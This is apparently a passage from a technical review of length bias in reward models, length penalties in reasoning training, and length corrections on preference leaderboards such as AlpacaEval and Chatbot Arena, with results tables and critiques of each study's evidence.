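These results are less circular than the error rates because the answers and the judge, GPT-4o, are new, although each request is still classed by its original pair of answers. If the classes were arbitrary, each assistant should do about equally well in both. But the balanced assistant lost 56% of length-sensitive comparisons and 34% of the others, and ODIN's assistant lost 40% and 22%. GPT-4o may prefer long answers, but a preference of constant strength would affect both classes. The pattern fits the claim that some open questions call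 for longer answers than others, and that a uniform correction harms performance on those questions.

The test was probably small, since every percentage for the two classes is an even number, as it would be with 50 requests per class. If so, the balanced assistant's 28 losses against 10 wins on length-sensitive requests are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain ALBM's overall 37 wins against 28 losses and ODIN's 13 wins against 20 losses on length-sensitive requests. The difference between classes is suggestive for both uniform corrections, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only a few percent of the time.

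ALBM's assistant also wrote more than the other two corrected assistants, and the win rates are not adjusted for length, so some of its advantage could come from the judge's bias toward longer text. Comparing the assistants at equal average length, as Chen and colleagues did for ODIN, would have separated the effect of distributing length better across requests from the effect of writing more overall.

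### Correcting by a learned curve

Zhao and colleagues object to something else in the earlier methods, which is that they assume a straight-line relationship between length and score. Their method, FiMi-RM, works in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias intact.
2. Train a very small network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict that model's scores from the number of tokens alone. The result is a curve of score against length.
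3. Continue training the reward model on the raters' comparisons while penalizing any correlation with the curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so that the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token fits this curve badly, because a penalty strong enough to cancel the rise below 100 tokens keeps subtracting at the same rate from longer answers, whose scores no longer rise with length. It would push a 400-token explanation's score well below what its content merits, even if the length bias were the same for every kind of request.

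The practical gain from the network's curve was small, though. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the network with a straight line, the assistant's length-adjusted win rate fell from 72.6% to 71.7%. With a polynomial curve, it was 67.1%, lower than the uncorrected model's.

They trained on chat data from the same collection as Bu and colleagues' chat test, using newer models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy is in percent:

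| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Gemma 2 9B, all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

FiMi-RM nearly equalized accuracy between the two kinds of pair. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points on one model and rose by 0.9 on the other, which agrees with Bu and colleagues' finding that removing length from chat scores loses almost nothing. In one training experiment, the corrected scores cut the assistant's average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its win rate over the starting model, not adjusted for length, from 61.7% to 67.3%. Accuracy on a separate instruction-following test rose from 17.4%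 to 19.0%. Chat assistants of this kind benefited from a correction that did not depend on the request.

The small network receives only the number of tokens, so the curve is the same for a greeting and a proof, and a developer cannot relax the correction for one class of request. The reward model, by contrast, receives the request as well. Because the penalty applies to the correlation over a whole batch, the model could in principle score longer answers higher on some requests and shorter answers higher on others, as long as the two effects cancel out. Zhao and colleagues don't test for this or report results by type of task. They do concede that the ideal correlation may not be zero, because people often rate thorough summaries and explanations above brief ones, and because users sometimes ask for a long answer. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned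 Modeling* addresses that last case with a reward model that also takes account of explicit length instructions.

### Correcting by causal pairs

Kim and colleagues' causal approach comes closest to separating an answer's length from its content. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. A language model then rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If B now scores above the shortened A, Kim and colleagues conclude that A had won because of its length, and they add a training pair that ranks B above the shortened A. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content, so that the reward model learns to score answers by content when their lengths match.

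They applied this to 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred, and made several rewrites of each. In 47% of the comparisons, more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

This design doesn't vary the role of length by request, but it may need to less than the others do. The same content should score the same whether it takes 60 tokens or 600, so an analysis that needs 600 tokens for its content keeps its advantage. In Grice's terms, the method is meant to remove the effect of wordiness on the score but not the effect of the amount of information.

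This depends on the rewrites preserving the content. Shortening a detailed explanation to the length of a brief one usually means dropping something. If the rewrite loses a useful step and the reward model prefers the brief answer, that preference is correct, but the procedure counts it as length bias and trains the model to rank the brief answer higher. Kim and colleagues filtered the rewrites with a classifier that checks for equivalent meaning, but it removed only about 1,000 of the 474,000 rewrites meant to keep the content. They also replaced the original preference labels with scores from a 3-billion-parameter reference model, so no human labels remained to catch such errors. These errors would be most common for long, dense answers.

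The test results give little reassurance. RewardBench asks a reward model to choose the better of two answers, so guessing gets 50%:

| RewardBench category | Uncorrected | ODIN | Causal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| Harder chat | 48.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| Average | 48.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

Kim and colleagues describe the corrected model as more balanced across categories, but this is only because its accuracy in every category ended up close to guessing. Average accuracy rose by two points even though accuracy on chat fell by almost 23. On comparisons from a public chatbot ranking in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what guessing would achieve, because the model had stopped choosing the longer answer by default but hadn't learned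 to recognize the better one.

On the harder RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1% on factual questions, but it fell from 35.0% to 24.4% on mathematics and from 27.5% to 19.7% on precise instruction-following. The reported average rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the five category scores reported for the uncorrected model average 29.3%, so the correction seems to have lowered the average.

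The assistant trained on these scores nevertheless did much better. Its average answer was little more than half as long, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The reward model barely beat guessing, so the assistant is unlikely to have learned much about content from it, and most of the improvement probably came from no longer rewarding padding. The comparison with ODIN is weak evidence, because Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN produced an assistant that won only 11.3%, compared with 25.7% for the model it started from.

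### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Length bias also appears with more recent preference data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on a newer collection from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score. The paper describes the data as having no explicit preference for length and attributes the bias to the standard training objective. It reports that its correction did not harm the trained assistant's reasoning or knowledge. As with ODIN's benchmarks, this rules out a large general loss, but the quality of long explanations could still have fallen.

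Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models have the opposite fault on school mathematics and overcorrect for length. They adjusted the scores with a probe, a simple function that estimates the influence of length from the reward model's internal representation, and then applied it to the more varied tasks of RewardBench 2. For two Skywork models and one from AllenAI, the adjustment changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10% and slightly reduced the overcorrection. The changes generally grew with length, reaching 20% on long answers in the AllenAI model. So even when the average error is small, it can be largest on the long answers that demanding requests tend to need.

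## Training experiments: uniform penalties against penalties scaled by difficulty

When a program can check the answer, training can reward correctness instead of a reward model's score, so there is no reward-model bias to correct. Researchers who train models on such problems can vary the length penalty alone and compare accuracy on easy and hard tests, which comes close to measuring D. Their results concern the length of the reasoning, or of the reasoning and answer combined.

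### How the solve rate comes free

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the others. Before any length term, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the group's average reward is the solve rate, s. Training needs these attempts anyway, so s provides a measure of each problem's difficulty without extra computation or labelling.

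The solve rate measures a problem's difficulty for one model at one point in training. A problem with a rate of 0.2 early in training may reach 0.9 later, and a penalty tied to the rate then becomes stricter automatically. Estimates of the solve rate are also noisy. If a model solves a problem one time in five, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one about 17% of the time, and a group of 16 about 3% of the time.

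### One easy problem and one hard one

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, compare a uniform penalty with a scaled one on a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow. Training allowed at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. Neither penalty applies to the first 14,000. For a longer attempt of l tokens, the reward is

R − λ(l − 14,000)/2,000

where R is the reward for the task itself. The uniform penalty sets λ to 1 for every attempt. The scaled penalty sets λ to the solve rate s for correct attempts and keeps it at 1 for wrong attempts and for those that run into the limit.

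Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one twice. In both groups, one correct attempt takes 15,000 tokens and all the others stay below 14,000. The advantages below are the rewards minus the group's average, before any division by the standard deviation:

| | Easy problem (s = 0.9) | Hard problem (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the long correct attempt, uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 |
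| Reward for the long correct attempt, scaled | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Its advantage, uniform | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Its advantage, scaled | −0.31 | +0.71 |
| Advantage of a shorter correct attempt, uniform | +0.15 | +0.85 |
| Advantage of a shorter correct attempt, scaled | +0.15 | +0.81 |

The scaled rule relaxes the penalty on the hard problem and leaves the penalty on the easy one almost unchanged. It is never stricter than the uniform rule, because s is at most 1.

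Under relative scoring, the uniform rule already affects the two problems differently. On the easy problem, the long attempt is compared with eight shorter correct ones, so training makes it less likely. On the hard problem, it is compared mostly with failures, so training makes it more likely even though the penalty halves its reward. Scaling the penalty by difficulty roughly doubles that reinforcement. But eight of the ten attempts at the hard problem are wrong, and scaling doesn't reduce the penalty for wrong attempts, so a model that explores a hard problem for 15,500 tokens and fails loses 0.75 under either rule.

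### Mathematics, science and code

Pardinas and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction-following and function calls, with the same data and algorithm for both penalties. They tested it with a more generous limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Test | Before training | Uniform penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
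| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |

The scaled penalty gave higher accuracy than the uniform penalty on all four tests. The gaps were largest on contest mathematics (6.6 points) and programming (3.1 points), which is consistent with uniform penalties mainly hurting demanding work. The 1.7-point gap on MMLU-Pro is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions alone, because with more than 12,000 questions that choice would typically shift the difference by only about half a point.

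The token counts fit the explanation less well. Responses under the scaled penalty were only 2% longer than under the uniform penalty on AIME, where accuracy rose most, but more than 25% longer on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Compared with the untrained model, the uniform penalty cut tokens by 33% on AIME and 57% on MMLU-Pro, while the scaled penalty cut them by 32% and 46%, so the uniform penalty differed more between the two tests. Neither penalty applies to attempts below 14,000 tokens, so most of the shortening on MMLU-Pro must have come indirectly, through habits learned on longer problems or through the rest of the training. The comparison has no run without a length penalty, which would have separated these effects.

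Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the uniformly trained model solved them. On the 19 easiest, the uniform model was right 96% of the time and the scaled model 94%. On the six hardest, the figures were 10% and 22%, and the scaled model's correct attempts were 7% longer. The five problems in between contributed more than twice as much to the overall gain as the six hardest did. On four of those five, the scaled model's correct attempts were 19% shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain that part of the gain. Sorting problems by one model's failures also makes the other model look better on the hardest ones, as it did in Hakim's study, but it can't produce the overall difference of 6.6 points.

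### The same models with and without a penalty

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, include the missing run. They trained Qwen3 base models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, under four rewards. The first was correctness alone. The second was a uniform penalty that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025, which gives a correct attempt

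1 − 0.1·σ

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the attempt's length relative to the others in its group. Wrong attempts earn 0. The third, called ASRR, subtracts up to 0.5 for length, but only on problems with a solve rate of at least about 0.75. The fourth is the paper's own method, CODA, which gives a correct attempt

1 + 0.2·(h − e)·σ

The weight e is 0 up to a solve rate of 0.75 and rises to 1 when every attempt succeeds. The weight h is 0 at solve rates of 0.25 or higher and rises to 1 as the rate approaches zero. CODA therefore lowers the reward for longer answers on easy problems and raises it on hard ones. At a solve rate of 0.9, the largest possible deduction for a correct attempt is 0.10 under the uniform rule, 0.30 under ASRR and 0.12 under CODA. At 0.2, the uniform rule still deducts up to 0.10, ASRR deducts nothing, and CODA adds up to 0.04.

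The table gives the change from training on correctness alone. "Easy" averages GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school word problems, and "hard" averages the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. Accuracy is in percentage points:

| Model and rule | Tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Tokens, hard | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, uniform | −57% | +0.2 | −32% | −2.9 |
| 4B, ASRR | −58% | +0.9 | −31% | −2.5 |
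| 4B, CODA | −82% | −0.1 | −8% | +0.4 |
| 8B, uniform | −57% | −0.1 | −12% | −2.8 |
| 8B, ASRR | −63% | −0.1 | −18% | −3.1 |
| 8B, CODA | −69% | 0.0 | −1% | +0.4 |
| 14B, uniform | −59% | −0.2 | −8% | −2.7 |
| 14B, ASRR | −69% | −0.3 | −8% | −4.8 |
| 14B, CODA | −68% | 0.0 | −2% | +0.4 |

For the uniform penalty, D is close to zero on easy problems and about −2.8 points on hard ones at all three sizes. Of these training experiments, this one gives the clearest support for the view that a uniform penalty harms demanding tasks more. On easy problems, the penalty cut token use by more than half but did not improve accuracy.

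A drop of 2.8 points means about 13 fewer correct attempts out of 480, on only 60 different problems, so each figure is uncertain by itself. But accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and contest year. On GPQA, the uniform penalty cut token use by 33% to 41% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Apparently a third or more of what the models wrote about these graduate-level science questions was unnecessary, even though the questions are hard for people.

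The bound in PACE can't explain the losses on AIME, because a correct attempt always earns at least 0.9, whatever its length. ASRR applies no length penalty to problems the model usually fails, yet it lost about as much on AIME as the uniform rule with the two smaller models, and more with the largest. These results suggest that the models learned to be brief on easy problems and became brief on hard ones too.

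Tests of CODA's separate parts on the 8-billion-parameter model support this. Without the bonus for hard problems, CODA only applies a penalty to easy ones, and average AIME accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 25.9% for training on correctness alone and 26.3% for the full method. Doubling the penalty on easy problems while keeping the bonus lowered AIME accuracy to 23.4% and reduced accuracy on the word problems by 1.4 points. Removing that penalty gave the highest average accuracy over all eight tests, 65.8% against 65.6% for the standard version, but used 20% more tokens. The bonus had to depend on correctness, because when Wu and colleagues also gave it to wrong attempts, responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate.

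They then checked whether the method depends on a balanced training set. An easy-skewed set combined 7,400 GSM8K problems with 1,000 from the lowest level of MATH. A hard-skewed set held 13,100 problems that another model had solved in less than 10% of 128 attempts. With the easy set, the penalty weight e soon dominated and h stayed near zero, and the reverse happened with the hard set, so the weights evidently respond to the difficulty of the training problems. Wu and colleagues report that the model trained on easy problems kept competitive accuracy on GSM8K with fewer tokens than ordinary training, and that the model trained on hard problems kept strong accuracy on AIME 2025. However, they compare these results with training on correctness alone, which doesn't show how much worse a uniform penalty would have done on the same skewed data.

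### Two comparisons with looser controls

*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) proposes the adaptive length penalty (ALP), which penalizes every attempt, right or wrong, in proportion to its length and to the problem's solve rate. The penalty per extra token is 4.5 times as large on a problem with a solve rate of 0.9 as on one with a rate of 0.2. ALP sets a minimum rate of 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, so that a small penalty still applies to problems the model never solves.

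Xiang and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty was the least efficient method on their harder benchmarks. The fixed penalty was again Arora and Zanette's, but the model tested was one that others had trained with it, on different data and for a different number of steps. Xiang and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a matched comparison. In their measurements, this model also adjusted its token use to difficulty quite well. It used 4.57 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 5.35 for ALP and 2.41 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model from which ALP's training started.

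Scaling by solve rate may not be what makes ALP work. At its coefficient of 10⁻⁷ per token, a 10,000-token attempt at a problem with a solve rate of 1 loses only 0.001 in reward. A penalty that small matters only when all attempts at a problem get the same result. In that case, as *APR* pointed out, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the coefficient, and it would cancel the solve rate too. Reducing the coefficient tenfold lengthened responses by 57% on MATH-500 and only 9% on AIME, which fits a partial cancellation. This interpretation is uncertain because ALP's formula uses the same symbol for an attempt's length and a normalizing constant.

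*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* describes the other comparison. The researchers trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the paper's powered length penalty, which weakens as responses grow, and with Arora and Zanette's uniform one. The table gives changes from the starting models for both studies:

| Model and rule | Easy test | Tokens | Accuracy | Hard test | Tokens | Accuracy |
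|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, uniform | GSM8K | −3% | +8.9 | AIME 2024 | −4% | +5.6 |
| 1.5B, powered | GSM8K | −43% | +9.8 | AIME 2024 | −15% | +6.0 |
| 7B, uniform | GSM8K | −86% | −3.4 | AIME 2024 | −24% | −6.0 |
| 7B, powered | GSM8K | −87% | −2.5 | AIME 2024 | −29% | +1.0 |
| 1.5B, ALP | MATH-500 | −72% | −1 | AIME 2024–25 | −42% | +2 |

In the 7-billion-parameter rows, the powered rule kept AIME accuracy while the uniform one lost six points. This result doesn't test the paper's argument for the powered rule, which is its leniency towards responses of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, because training used only GSM8K problems and cut attempts off at 2,000 tokens. The difference in AIME accuracy must come from how the two rules treated short solutions to school problems. Both rules also lowered the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K, so shortening solutions from 1,629 tokens to about 220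 can reduce accuracy even on easy problems.

ALP's gain on AIME may be partly due to the token limit. Xiang and colleagues capped every response at 4,096 tokens, and the starting model's responses averaged 3,906, so it must often have been cut off before giving an answer. A model that writes less can score higher under such a cap even if its reasoning has become slightly worse.

### The case for plain truncation

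Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that earlier work blamed the wrong thing. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, used the bluntest rule available, which gives an attempt no reward if it exceeds 4,000 tokens, whatever the problem. In their account, accuracy falls under such a rule because the learning algorithm handles the resulting rewards badly, and they identify three faults:

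1. Cutting attempts off makes rewards more erratic, which distorts the advantages when GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead.
2. The algorithm ignores updates that would change a token's probability too much. The ignored tokens were only about 1% of the total, but they included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning. Raising the upper limit lets the model keep learning from them.
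3. Early in training, nearly half the problems gave no reward on any of 16 attempts, and later about 40% gave full reward on every attempt. They discard both kinds and draw new problems until the batch is full.

With only the first repair, accuracy on AIME 2024 recovered to about three points above ordinary GRPO at similar length. Without the third repair, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the cap was 4,000, because easy problems had come to dominate. With all three, the model first shortened its responses and then lengthened them to use the available space.

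These are the changes from the starting models. The first two are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the third, NVIDIA's Nemotron, was a stronger reasoning model to begin with:

| Model and rule | Tokens, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Tokens, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, truncation | −70% | +2.6 | −79% | +4.6 |
| 7B, truncation | −59% | +0.6 | −76% | +0.2 |
| 7B, truncation by difficulty | −63% | +0.6 | −78% | −1.5 |
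| Nemotron 8B, truncation | −40% | −0.4 | −61% | −2.9 |
| Nemotron 8B, merged | −35% | −0.2 | −49% | +0.3 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that uniform limits need not hurt accuracy on hard problems. The cap removed at least three quarters of the tokens on AIME, a larger share than on MATH, and accuracy didn't fall. Much of the saving came from wrong responses, which shrank from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its correct responses shrank from 245 to 108.

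That evidence is weakened by its comparison with an untrained model, because the benefit of further training could hide a loss from the cap. Nemotron, which had less to gain from the public training data, also lost 2.9 points on AIME, about as much as the uniform penalty lowered accuracy in Wu and colleagues' matched runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to training data too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the accuracy by merging: they kept the largest quarter of the changes that training had made to the model's parameters, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. The recovery came with longer answers on AIME, the harder test, where the merged model wrote 30% more than the truncated one, compared with 8% more on MATH.

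The other weakness is that the truncated model solves fewer problems when given several attempts. With four attempts at each AIME problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% of them at least once, and the truncated model solved 66.7%. With 16 attempts, the figures were 83.3% and 75.2%. Single-attempt accuracy was the same, so the truncated model had become more reliable on some problems and had nearly stopped solving others. Truncation may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model solves even without a length cap. The loss may not matter to someone with limited time, because the shorter responses are much faster to generate. The truncated model reached 83.3% in 85 seconds with 256 attempts, while the original took 221 seconds to reach it with 16.

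Liu and colleagues also combined their repairs with three more elaborate penalties and found that all of them traded length against accuracy along the same curve, with none better on both. They then built a version that adjusts to difficulty, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the model solves at least half the time and 4,000 on the rest. After 150 more training steps, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's token use by a further 10% on average. AIME responses shrank by 11% and MATH responses by 9%, so the tighter limit on easy problems again shortened responses to hard ones.

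The two positions conflict less than they appear to. DLER's third repair removes problems with solve rates of 0 and 1, so the recipe responds to difficulty even though its cap does not. A cap also doesn't penalize responses that already fit within it, whereas a uniform penalty keeps rewarding the shortest correct attempt. But the claim that only the optimization matters is too strong. Pardinas and colleagues used versions of the second and third repairs and still found the scaled penalty 6.6 points better on AIME. Wu and colleagues avoided the first fault by not dividing by each group's standard deviation, but their uniform penalty still lowered scores by almost three points. Nobody has yet settled the question by training the same model under DLER's full recipe with a uniform penalty, a scaled penalty and no penalty.

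### What a shorter response leaves out

These studies test only mathematics, code, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, all of which have answers that a program can check. Pardinas and colleagues also trained on summarizing and creative writing, but the reward was the share of checkable instructions that the text obeyed, such as a required format, so a summary that followed the format could earn the full reward even if it missed the main point.

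The penalties also count every token the model produces, so they shorten the explanation along with the reasoning. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* gives the example of a problem in which two friends need $200 and have earned $83 and $91 at a car wash. The original model used 265 tokens to work out the sum and then write a separate explanation for the user, with headed steps. After training, the model used 54 tokens to write two short sentences and the answer, $26. The benchmark scores both responses as correct, although a child learning arithmetic might have wanted the separate explanation that the second one omits.

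## Leaderboard data: one length correction for all prompts

Someone who asked for an answer can notice a missing explanation that an automatic check does not test for. Preference leaderboards rank assistants using such judgments, made by people or by an AI judge in their place. Longer answers tend to win, so several leaderboards estimate the effect of length and remove it before ranking the models. They usually use a single estimate for all kinds of requests.

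### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The correction behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. For each of the test's 805 instructions, the AI judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the answer of the model under test, m, is better than that of the baseline model, b. Dubois and colleagues fit these probabilities with a regression:

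P(m preferred | x) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_mb · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The three terms are:

1. θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
2. Δ is how much longer m's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions, and φ_mb is the length coefficient. The tanh function makes large differences count for little more than moderate ones. It rises by 0.76 over the first standard deviation and by only 0.03 over the third.
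3. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

The corrected win rate answers the question of what would happen if both answers had the same length. Δ is then zero, the length term disappears, and the win rate is the average over all instructions of

logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The length coefficient φ_mb depends on the two models but not on the instruction x, so it is the same for a greeting and a bug report. The difficulty γ_x varies by instruction, but the formula adds it to the length term instead of multiplying the two. It therefore affects how hard an instruction is to win without changing how much of a win the regression attributes to length.

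### An answer that needs to be longer

In an invented example, a model answers 50 simple questions and 50 debugging requests. Its answers to the simple questions match the baseline's in length and quality, so it wins half of those comparisons. On the debugging requests, it writes 300 more tokens than the baseline because it explains how to fix the fault, and it wins 80% of the time. Its raw win rate is 65%.

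The standard deviation of the length difference is 150 tokens, so the tanh term is 0 for the simple questions and tanh(2), or 0.96, for the debugging requests. Without the difficulty term, the regression fits these results exactly. A model term of 0 gives 50% on the simple questions, and a φ of 1.44 gives 80% on the debugging requests. Setting the length term to zero then gives 50% on both. This removes the model's advantage, although all of it came from a useful explanation.

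A second model might add 300 tokens of padding to the same 50 answers, and the judge might prefer them just as often. The data would be identical, and so would the corrected score of 50%.

The real regression is less extreme. If the baseline also loses to most other models on debugging, the difficulty term can account for part of the advantage. Dubois and colleagues also added a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term explains as much as it can before length does. They did this to counter a trick in which a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves its good ones alone. The short answers then lose more often, and the regression attributes those losses to length. When they tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty on φ and 12.2% with it. The truncated answers were worse because they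 lacked content, and the correction wrongly attributed some of that difference to length.

On ordinary answers, the correction changed the ranking considerably. On the March 2024 leaderboard, it raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving the model up 20 places. That model's answers averaged 1,140 characters. A model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places.

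Dubois and colleagues also tested six models with instructions to be concise or detailed. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The length correction changed these to 41.9% and 51.6%. Even after correction, all six models lost more when asked to be concise than they gained when asked for detail. The concise answers may have left out something useful, in which case the correction doesn't always remove real differences in quality. But the same pattern would appear if the correction left some length bias that weakens as answers grow.

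The main evidence for the correction is that corrected scores agree more closely with Chatbot Arena. This evidence is modest, since it comes from 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. Arena's voters also tend to favour longer answers, so the closer agreement suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people do, but it doesn't establish that the corrected score measures quality. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaEval's instructions are relatively simple, so the agreement provides little evidence about demanding work.

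### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the site's correction, called style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. For length alone it is

P(A preferred) = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ · z]

where the β values are the models' strengths and z is the length difference divided by the combined length, (n_A − n_B)/(n_A + n_B), then rescaled to a standard unit. The corrected ranking uses only the β values. LMSYS estimated γ at 0.267 for length alone and at 0.249 with formatting included. The largest formatting coefficient, for lists, was 0.031.

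With γ at 0.267, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 57%, and the correction brings it back to 50%. If the debugging answers in the example were one unit longer than their rivals, their 80% win rate would be corrected to about 75%. Arena's correction is smaller than AlpacaEval's was in the example because Arena uses one coefficient for all models, so it deducts the average advantage associated with a unit of length. AlpacaEval estimates a separate coefficient for each model and can deduct the whole advantage associated with that model's longer answers.

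The effect of a length correction also depends on how the leaderboard measures length. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs the SEAL Showdown leaderboard on votes from users of its own chat application. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), its correction uses the plain difference in tokens. On Chatbot Arena, z is the same for answers of 100 and 150 tokens as for answers of 1,000 and 1,500. On SEAL Showdown, the deduction for the second pair is ten times as large. A single coefficient therefore weighs more heavily on tasks with long answers on SEAL Showdown than on Chatbot Arena.

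These are some of the changes in rank from controlling for length alone:

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 |
| Chatbot Arena, hard prompts | Grok-2-mini | 5 | 12 |
| Chatbot Arena, hard prompts | GPT-4o mini | 4 | 7 |
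| Chatbot Arena, hard prompts | Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 7 |
| SEAL Showdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more places on hard prompts than overall, but this doesn't mean that length had a larger effect there. Many models share a rank, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

### What the votes can't separate

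Both kinds of correction assume that length itself does not affect quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption formally for a similar correction to reward models: given the lengths of two answers, the expected difference in their true quality is zero. That is false in the debugging example, where the longer answers were the ones that contained the fix.

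LMSYS concedes in its post that length and quality may rise together in ways the analysis doesn't capture. Its example is a step-by-step explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS proposes randomized trials as a remedy. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the controls to emoji and emotional tone, and the post on Arena's current site still describes the analysis as observational.

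A separate coefficient for each kind of request would help if voters reward padding more in some tasks than in others, but it couldn't separate useful explanation from padding in the debugging example, where both led to the same votes. To tell them apart, a leaderboard would need to show voters longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content, chosen at random.

### Coefficients by kind of request

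Published figures for separate kinds of request are scarce. LMSYS's post gives the changes in rank for hard prompts but no length coefficient for hard prompts, coding or creative writing. Scale AI sorted its requests by task and found that 12.4% concerned coding and 4.0% reasoning, but its report doesn't give length coefficients by task either. Scale AI's correction must therefore mostly reflect how people vote on conversation and general questions, though it also applies to code.

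Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a separate length coefficient for factual lookups in *Search Arena*. Over seven weeks in 2025 they collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models with web search. Voters tended to prefer longer answers even on factual lookups, but less strongly than over all requests. The length coefficient was 0.156 for factual lookups, which made up 19.3% of prompts, and 0.334 overall. In an otherwise even contest, one unit of extra length went with a 54% chance of winning on factual lookups and 58% overall.

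The main text gives no confidence interval for either coefficient. If factual lookups make up the same share of votes as of prompts, the smaller coefficient is based on about 2,400 votes and has a standard error of at least 0.04. In that case, the gap of 0.18 between the coefficients is unlikely to be due to chance, provided that both analyses measure length in the same units.

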